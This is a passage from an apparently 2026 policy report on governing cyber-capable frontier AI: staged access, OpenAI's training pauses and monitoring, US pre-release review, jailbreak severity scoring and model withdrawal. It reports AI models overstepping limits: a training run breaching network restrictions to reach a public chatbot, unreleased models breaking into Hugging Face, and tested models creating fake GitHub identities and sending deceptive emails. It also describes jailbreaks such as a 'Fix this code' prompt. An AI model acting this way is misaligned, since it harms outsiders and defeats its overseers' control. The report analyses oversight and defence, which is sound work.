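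Defenders also have to use early access to fix flaws. CSIS found that AI-based defence had produced its best results in controlled tests or pilot projects, and had not yet spread widely. Finding a flaw takes a model and some computing power, but fixing it can depend on volunteers with little time or a power company that cannot easily shut down its equipment. Many of the flaws that AI finds remain unfixed, so finding more does not by itself mean that defenders are ahead.

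### Who is left out, and who gains

The people with the least time and money to apply may need the tools most. CSIS recommends public money and technical help for open-source maintainers, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities. Individual Daybreak members need a paid plan and a hardware key, and they cannot apply directly for Red access, even if they maintain software that large companies depend on. For a time, Glasswing included no European public bodies.

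Developers have tried to reach some of these groups indirectly. OpenAI joined the security firm Trail of Bits in a project called Patch the Planet. More than 30 open-source projects had signed up by June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. They include Python, a popular programming language, and cURL, a tool that many programs use to transfer data. By September, security companies were also offering more than 35 products and services that used Daybreak models. A small business that can afford one of these can buy it without joining the programme.

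Those arrangements let security companies with early access sell better products than their excluded competitors can, and the developer gains customers who build their work around its model. Daybreak's enterprise members also got Astra before other businesses did, although Astra is useful for much besides security, including spreadsheets and web design. Developers can reasonably start with customers they have already checked. But if they also use that vetting to decide who gets the best general-purpose model first, excluded companies have good reason to ask how they chose whom to admit.

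Each extra partner brings a new risk of a leak. A developer and a government can disagree about whom to trust, as they did over SK Telecom, and even an honest partner can lose control of an account or employ someone who misuses it. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year (an invented figure), and that the chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak is then about 39% with 50 partners, 87% with 200, and close to certain with 2,000. The people running a large programme therefore have to expect leaks and be able to detect them, while those running a small one can put more of their effort into selecting partners carefully.

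A leak from a hosted model would usually mean that an outsider is using someone else's account. This is serious, but the developer can close the account.

### What happened with GPS

During the 1990s, the US military ran its satellite navigation system, GPS, with two levels of access. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast a civilian signal with deliberate errors, which could throw a position off by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors with secret codes. The government wanted to let everyone use the system without giving enemies the accuracy that its own forces had.

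The plan caused problems for American troops within months. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent troops to the Gulf faster than it could supply them with military receivers. It bought thousands of civilian ones instead, and some soldiers got theirs from their families. The military switched off the deliberate errors so that its own troops could find their way, though this could also help Iraqi forces with civilian receivers. It restored the errors in 1991, after the war.

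Civilians found a way around Selective Availability, the error that the US military deliberately added to the public GPS signal. A ground station that knows its exact position can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so one part of the government was correcting an error that another part had added. President Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000. By then the military had shown that it could deny GPS within a particular region, so it could protect itself in a war without degrading the signal worldwide.

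Staged releases of AI models can fail for similar reasons. In an emergency, a government may find that its own hospitals, contractors and junior staff depend on the public version, so that the restriction hurts the people it was supposed to favour. Competing models can also make a restriction pointless, as the Coast Guard's corrections did for GPS. However, opening a model like Astra to everyone in an emergency could be far more dangerous than switching off the GPS errors was. A more accurate position helps an attacker aim, but the attacker still needs a weapon and people to use it, while such a model can do much of the attack itself.

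### OpenAI's emergency stops

A developer can pause its own work without a government order. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new security rules.

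The company used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to expand its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Requiring staff to justify continuing makes sense when a model might be attacking someone else's computers. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI will not charge customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

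OpenAI stopped training again a month later. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI ended the run permanently.

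OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Before restarting, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then attack the system again to look for others, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

The second incident suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, although the new monitoring apparently worked quickly. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI drew the broader conclusion that a developer should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

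Both stops affected work inside the company. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running during the September pause. Withdrawing a model from sale takes more restraint, because the developer loses income and its customers lose a tool at once. Anthropic's dispute with the administration is partly about whether the company showed that restraint in June.

### Whether competition weakens restraint

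Developers have a reason to keep pauses short, because a rival can release a better model and take their customers in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to go public when OpenAI announced its August pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to check a model's behaviour from inside the company.

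Developers may also feel that stopping achieves little if others carry on. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in August of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". This concern could justify helping defenders sooner, but it could equally justify finishing the next model before a less careful competitor does.

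Even so, OpenAI stopped twice in three months, each time accepting delays that its rivals did not have to share. Anthropic also held back some work after its models reached real outside systems during security tests. 北京商报 reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze part of its training and paused work it considered inessential. Restraint can also have business advantages. Freedman thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and a company that causes a serious attack may lose far more than it would from a two-week pause.

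OpenAI launched Astra only 16 days after announcing the August pause. Its engineers may have fixed the important problems by then, having worked on many of them since July. But OpenAI had the final say on both the standard for resuming and whether the evidence met it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it resumed because the work was safe or because waiting had become too expensive.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and hinted at a joint plan, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed levels of ability. It argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, while common rules would bind its rivals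 too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first level should be and what a developer must do to pass it.

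## Government review before release

When OpenAI proposed shared rules in November, the US government already had its own procedure for examining powerful models before release, although much of it was secret. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump told officials to create the procedure (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026, Section 3).

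Some government testing already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models to the Commerce Department for testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Section 3 put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models matter most and gave officials a role in choosing who gets them first.

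### The steps in Section 3

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework for using it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA.
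3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Officials have to protect the developer's secrets during that time.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model. Section 3 doesn't limit how long the partners can have it before the public does, so a covered model could reach ordinary customers much more than a month after officials first see it. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said an earlier draft, which Trump chose not to sign, had allowed 90 days for the government's review.

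Section 3 also sets no standard that a model must meet. Officials can examine the model, but the text sets out no procedure for responding if they find something alarming. Under its last clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That denial applies only to Section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, as it did ten days later. Another clause prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order, so a developer could not rely on the order in court if a review ran past 30 days.

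The NSA is an obvious choice to judge models' cyber abilities because it has some of the government's best experts on breaking into computers. But it also spies on foreign networks, and it could use a model that finds security flaws to do so. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers outside the US may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments may object. The firm also points out that classified criteria bypass the public comments that US agencies usually invite when they set standards.

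### What is known about the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the three companies returned joint edits. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

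The administration had still not published the AI framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The executive order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

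Most of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch.
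- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it.

Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But a developer that has already set a launch date will be reluctant to make large changes. A late review also misses anything the model does inside the company before the review. One of the OpenAI models that broke into parts of Hugging Face in July was unreleased.

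Nolan quotes Axios as reporting that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but it is unclear whose employees this means. She takes it to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the rule would partly address the problem of internal use. But it may mean government employees, because the executive order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access.

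It is also unclear which companies have joined. Nolan reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But agreeing to a framework does not commit a company to submitting any particular model. The government has not published a list of signatories or of models it has reviewed.

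In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", after meeting Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and strong internal controls. It does not replace the Section 3 review.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

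OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through similar steps in June and July, before the framework existed. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, including at meetings between Sam Altman and the White House in early June. Altman also discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June.

Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. The limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, the cheapest.

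The government had some reason for concern. Officials had treated the Mythos models as a dangerous new level of ability, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while generating about a third as much text. However, OpenAI rated Sol below Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

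OpenAI cooperated but objected to the arrangement. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from defenders and other customers. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release. According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers".

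The government's role in choosing the companies is less certain. Axios reported that officials had approved them, while OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI's wording could mean that it chose the companies and informed officials, who may or may not have been able to reject any. Altman's complaint fits Axios' version better.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. OpenAI used the 13-day restricted period for further testing, including checks on whether the safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. Neither OpenAI nor the administration has reported finding a serious danger during the delay, so it is hard to judge how much the delay improved security.

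### GPT-6 Astra and later models

Astra was a more obvious candidate for review, since OpenAI rated it Critical. Yet in its statements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI attributed the delays to its own Preparedness Framework and did not mention federal clearance. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the US government was among the first testers of the version with fewer restrictions. This shows that officials had access to Astra, but not that they reviewed it before launch.

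| Step in Section 3 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director decides whether the model is covered | The framework did not exist yet | No public decision |
| Government gets access | About a month before the limited release | Among the first testers of the less restricted version; no public start date |
| Trusted partners get access | About 20 companies on 26 June | Daybreak's enterprise customers on 3 September |
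| Public gets access | 9 July | Planned for the days after 3 September |

The government had time to review Astra before its launch. OpenAI first warned about the model almost four weeks before the launch, and may have briefed officials earlier. But the dates would also fit a launch that depended only on OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI's silence about a review proves little, because the company may have agreed to keep one confidential.

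The same uncertainty applies to later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Google has been more open about one earlier case, saying on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). That was also before officials had finished the framework, so no public example shows the finished procedure from beginning to end.

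### Is it licensing in practice?

Under Section 3, developers do not need a licence. Adam Conner nonetheless argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration has built "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, published the paper.

Conner's argument depends heavily on the order of 12 June. The order showed every developer that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market within hours, which made a request to delay a launch much harder to refuse. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted restrictions that it openly disliked. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

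Some critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

The timing only partly supports Conner. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost its models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fear of similar treatment can't explain why that work began, though it could explain why OpenAI later accepted tighter limits than it had expected.

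By David Sacks' account of the June calls, Anthropic had already faced something close to Conner's scenario, turning down a voluntary request and receiving a compulsory one within hours. Anthropic disputes much of this account. The request was also about a model already on sale with a reported jailbreak, so officials might react less strongly if a developer declined to submit a new model for review.

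The administration's defenders can point out that no law requires a developer to take part. Just Security argues that officials could not legally require the review without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop them if they tried. This legal limit matters most to a company willing to sue. A two-week delay may cost less than a lawsuit, and a company that wins in court still has to deal with the same officials when it releases its next model.

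The delay to GPT-5.6 was also short, and there is a real security reason to check such models. Even Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. De Mooy (2026) also criticizes the secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, but thinks a review before release is reasonable in principle. Governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades.

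For OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 release worked much like a licensed one, because the company wanted to launch widely but waited until officials agreed. But one release under improvised rules is weak evidence of a permanent licensing system. A better test would come if a developer declined the review and launched anyway. If officials took no action against it, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary.

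In some ways the present arrangement gives developers less assurance than a licence would. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government approved Fable 5 before its launch. If so, a developer can cooperate fully and still not know whether the approval will last. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of licensing, because it came after the launch and was not based on agreed thresholds or formal tests.

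De Mooy suggests several ways to limit officials' discretion. The review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials would give written reasons for any restriction, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. Under these rules, the GPT-5.6 preview might have lasted just as long, but OpenAI would have known when it had to end.

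### What secrecy protects and what it hides

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If developers had the questions, a model could learn the answers in training and get a misleading score, as OpenAI feared with Astra and ExploitBench. Foreign governments could also learn which attacks the NSA considers feasible. Developers would be unwise to show officials an unreleased model if a competitor could then read how it works.

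The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems that collect large amounts of sensitive information about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

But these reasons do not justify hiding everything. De Mooy compares the framework with export rules for encryption. The government published the key lengths that triggered controls, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, but it kept its assessment methods classified.

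An equivalent number for AI is harder to find. Some laws and proposals use the amount of computing in training, such as 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows this figure in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing. Extra training can also add new abilities with little more computing. De Mooy would use a published figure only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities.

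Secrecy also hides which organisations benefit. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have approved early access, with no published criteria for choosing them. As with Daybreak, early access can put these organisations ahead of competitors who have to wait. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Smaller developers did not have that opportunity, and some worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

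Conner worries most about political favouritism. He imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election while refusing the Democrats, or delaying a model when the president's family has invested in a competitor. He offers no evidence that either has happened. However, a federal judge ruled in August that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so the possibility is worth taking seriously.

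Outsiders could check for some kinds of favouritism if officials published the names of approved partners, the length of each review and the outcome. Even an administration that treated everyone fairly would find this useful, because there is currently no public record it could use to answer accusations of favouritism. Some names might have to stay secret, such as that of a contractor working on a classified weapons system, but the government could still publish the rest.

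The government seems to have become less open about testing. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argues that the public therefore cannot judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or whether a company has met them.

### Testing in Britain and registration in China

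The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before launch, with the developers' cooperation. It has no power to block a release and does not choose a model's first customers. It publishes many of its results, so other researchers can question its methods and customers can see how a model behaved in testing.

AISI has also reported failures in its own testing. Nolan describes how Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safety classifiers. The American reviewers may face similar dangers when they test a model's full abilities, and under a secret process the public might never learn of an accident.

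China has a compulsory system, but it is mainly concerned with political content. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register any generative AI service they offer to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion. Regulators pay close attention to politically forbidden content, so a service can satisfy them without anyone measuring how well its model breaks into networks. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services, which Chinese businesses can use to check whether a service has official approval. The United States has no public list of the models its government has reviewed.

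## Judging a reported weakness and choosing a response

No review before launch will find every way around a model's safeguards, so developers and officials also have to judge the weaknesses that people report afterwards. A report that someone has jailbroken a powerful model may mean very little. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that all such models are vulnerable in principle, because training only teaches them roughly where to draw the line between safe and dangerous requests.

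The advantage has shifted between defenders and attackers. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak in its defences. A month later AISI developed a stronger attack that needs only the model's responses. By April AISI could find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Few frontier models would stay online for long if every such discovery led to a shutdown.

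### Anthropic's four criteria

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that developers had none for which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic had started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
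- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

In a fuller draft from early July, Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

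Reviewers can raise the level this sum gives but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if someone has already used the jailbreak to find an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. This is a sensible precaution when a developer scores its own model, because the developer would usually like a low score. But it doesn't help much if the developer scores the four criteria too low.

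Capability gain also changes with time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in popular logging software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer from the same model would score zero. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by leading AI developers, likewise warns that today's advanced ability may become ordinary defensive practice. Officials who restrict a model because of its rating therefore need to recheck the rating when rivals catch up.

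CNAS has a four-part test that mostly overlaps with Anthropic's but adds depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out alone. Depth matters for hacking because breaking into a company network takes dozens of steps, and a trick that produces one forbidden answer may fail at the next step. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, so that the developer would not be the only judge.

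### Two hypothetical jailbreaks

Suppose each criterion has a score from 0 to 4, and consider two invented cases. In the first, a post on a public forum contains a prompt that gets a model to point out one flaw in an old web program. Any free scanner would also find that flaw. In the second, members of a criminal group share a technique that gets a model to find unknown flaws in many kinds of software and write exploits for them, usually by the second try.

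| | Forum prompt | Criminal group's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free tools find the same flaw | 4: speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | 0: works on one flaw | 4: works on many kinds of software |
| Ease of weaponization | 4: works at once | 3: may need a second try |
| Discoverability | 4: anyone can read it | 2: circulates in a closed group |
| Result | CJS-0, because the capability gain is zero | 13 out of 16, so high or critical |

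The forum prompt would probably get more press, since any journalist could try it, but it gives attackers nothing new.

However, two weaknesses with the same total score can need different responses. If the forum prompt gave attackers a slight advantage on a few flaws, it might score 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 8 across the other two measures, for a total of 10. A technique as powerful as the criminals', but harder to use and known only to one trusted laboratory, might score 4, 4, 2 and 0, which is also 10. A routine filter would be enough for the first, but the second would be a disaster if it leaked, so the developer should fix it urgently while it is still secret. Reviewers could use their discretion to raise the second score, but they would have to look beyond the total to see the need.

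### From a company draft to an industry proposal

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel covers only one kind of jailbreak. Even so, AI Frontiers considers it unusually open, because most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

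In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

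Rival developers are more likely to accept a scale from the Forum than one from Anthropic. But the Forum's members build the models that people will be scoring, and no government has to follow the result. Experience with CVSS also suggests some caution, because its base score measures how bad a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to attack it. Companies that fix the highest scores first can spend a lot of time on flaws that nobody exploits.

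A common scale would still have been useful in June, because the government and Anthropic could have argued about the jailbreak's score instead of whether it was a "national security threat".

### What the Amazon finding showed

Amazon's technique came down to the words "Fix this code", according to a blog post by Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so asking for a repair can also reveal the flaw. Moussouris calls this "Defense Oriented Prompting" and considers it something defenders do, not a jailbreak, The Decoder reports. Anthropic accepts that the technique bypassed Fable 5's safeguards but calls it a borderline case.

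Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the one exploit that Fable 5 had produced. If these tests are right, the capability gain was zero and the finding would rate CJS-0.

The result is less comforting because Anthropic's own draft lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. In that one case, the safeguards failed, even if the output was available elsewhere. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were easy examples, so it can't show what the technique would have produced on much harder code.

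Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information but not enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a tenth as many failures as a rate of 99%. Both figures apply only to this technique, not to jailbreaks in general.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags, but even a low rate of false alarms can matter when few requests are dangerous. Suppose users make 10 million coding requests a day, 1,000 of them use Amazon's technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 990 of the 1,000 attempts and about 100,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of blocked requests would be harmless. Users whose harmless requests were blocked would get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which makes the mistake less serious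 but still annoying.

Most of this evidence, including the account of CAISI's favourable tests of the old and new safeguards, comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. Lutnick did write on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His post supports the claim that the government was satisfied with the new version but doesn't show what officials thought of the old one. Three weeks after the model returned, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated the original finding.

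The most worrying public evidence about Fable 5 comes from AISI, the British government's testers, not from Amazon. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, cited by CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's technique worked on only some kinds of request. AISI's staff are among the best in the world at finding jailbreaks, so what takes them days might take a criminal group far longer.

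Independent testing in July was more favourable to Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while some of its rivals were far weaker. But it almost certainly tested the version with the new classifier, so the result doesn't show how strong the safeguards were on 12 June.

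On the public evidence, Amazon's finding was minor. But the administration has published no technical evidence, and one of the other companies that reportedly called officials may have found something worse. The judgement could change if the government released its own assessment.

### A rule for withdrawing a model

A simple rule can help to separate the questions that the two sides were arguing about. A developer or government should withdraw a model when

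*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that someone will use the jailbreak for a serious attack before a fix is ready. *H* is the harm the attack would do beyond what attackers could manage with other tools. *C* is the loss from withdrawing the model, including break-ins that defenders would have used it to prevent.

Suppose a fix will take two weeks. Withdrawing the model for that long would cost customers $100 million in lost work and allow another $50 million of damage from flaws that defenders fail to find, so *C* is $150 million. These numbers, like the others in this table, are invented.

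| Situation | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, and no other model has the ability | 2% | $10 billion | $200 million | Withdraw |
| Strong evidence, but rivals offer almost the same ability | 2% | $0.5 billion | $10 million | Keep online |
| No other model has the ability, but the report has only a one in four chance of being right | 0.5% | $10 billion | $50 million | Keep online and test the report |
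| The same weak evidence, but a much worse possible attack | 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million | Withdraw |

The probability of an attack must be at least 1.5% to justify a withdrawal when no other model has the ability, and at least 30% when rivals offer almost the same thing. Competition also lowers the cost of withdrawal, *C*, because customers and defenders can switch to another model, but in this example *C* would have to fall below $10 million to change the decision.

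In June, Anthropic was in effect arguing for the second row of the table, while officials seem to have been closer to the fourth.

Anyone can use the fourth row to justify a shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials who rely on that argument should at least be able to describe how the attack would happen and why weaker models wouldn't be enough for it. They should also test the report at once by running the reported prompts on several models, which may take only hours and can move a case from one row to another.

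Switching the model off during those tests isn't always worthwhile. If the risk and the cost are spread evenly over the two weeks, leaving the model online for a day in the third case adds about $3.6 million of expected harm, while shutting it down for a day costs about $10.7 million. A shutdown would be worthwhile if the technique had just become public and attackers were rushing to use it.

Officials should apply the rule to each model separately. The probability of misuse, the added harm and the lost defence all differed between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, yet the order of 12 June treated the two alike.

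Some of the harm from withdrawing a model lasts after the model comes back. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck describes a "chilling effect" on security leaders, who are now wary of depending on a model that can be pulled from the world market. If they go back to slower tools, some flaws will stay open longer. Developers also tend to count all of their own lost sales but only part of the harm to others, which is a good reason not to let them assess the total harm alone.

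### Responses from mildest to strongest

The rule compares withdrawing a model with doing nothing, but there are usually several options in between. Suppose that in the first case in the table, a filter could immediately remove 99% of the risk for $5 million. The expected harm would fall from $200 million to $2 million, and spending another $150 million on a shutdown to remove the rest would make no sense.

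| Response | What the developer does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | Blocks the reported technique | Users whose harmless requests look similar |
| One function off | Disables a risky feature, such as running code | Everyone who relies on that feature |
| Fallback model | Sends risky requests to an older model | Users who need the stronger model for that work |
| Identity checks | Makes users prove who they are | People without suitable documents, or who value their privacy |
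| Country blocks | Refuses users from particular countries | Everyone in those countries, including defenders |
| Partners only | Serves a list of vetted organisations | The public and smaller defenders |
| Full shutdown | Switches the model off | Everyone |

This order is approximate. A country block is milder than a partners-only release for most people, but for a hospital in a blocked country it has the same effect as a full shutdown.

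Anthropic's criteria can help a developer choose a response. If a jailbreak is narrow, a filter for that technique should be enough. A broad jailbreak that takes great skill to use may justify switching off a function or sending all security work to an older model while engineers look for the underlying cause. If a technique is powerful, broad, easy to use and already public, the developer may have to limit the model to partners or shut it down. CNAS also suggests helping the likely targets strengthen their systems, which can be done without changing the model.

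A developer can also send requests to an older model much faster than it can train and test a new classifier, which took Anthropic about two weeks in June. So it may be best to start with a fairly strong temporary measure and relax it when the classifier is ready. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. But its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and most officials would want the company to act well before then.

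In June the response moved from the strongest measures towards the mildest, ending with a new filter and the same fallback model as before. On 12 June, Anthropic could have offered to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the filter was ready. It's not publicly known whether either side suggested this, or whether officials would have accepted it.

### Why nationality is hard to check

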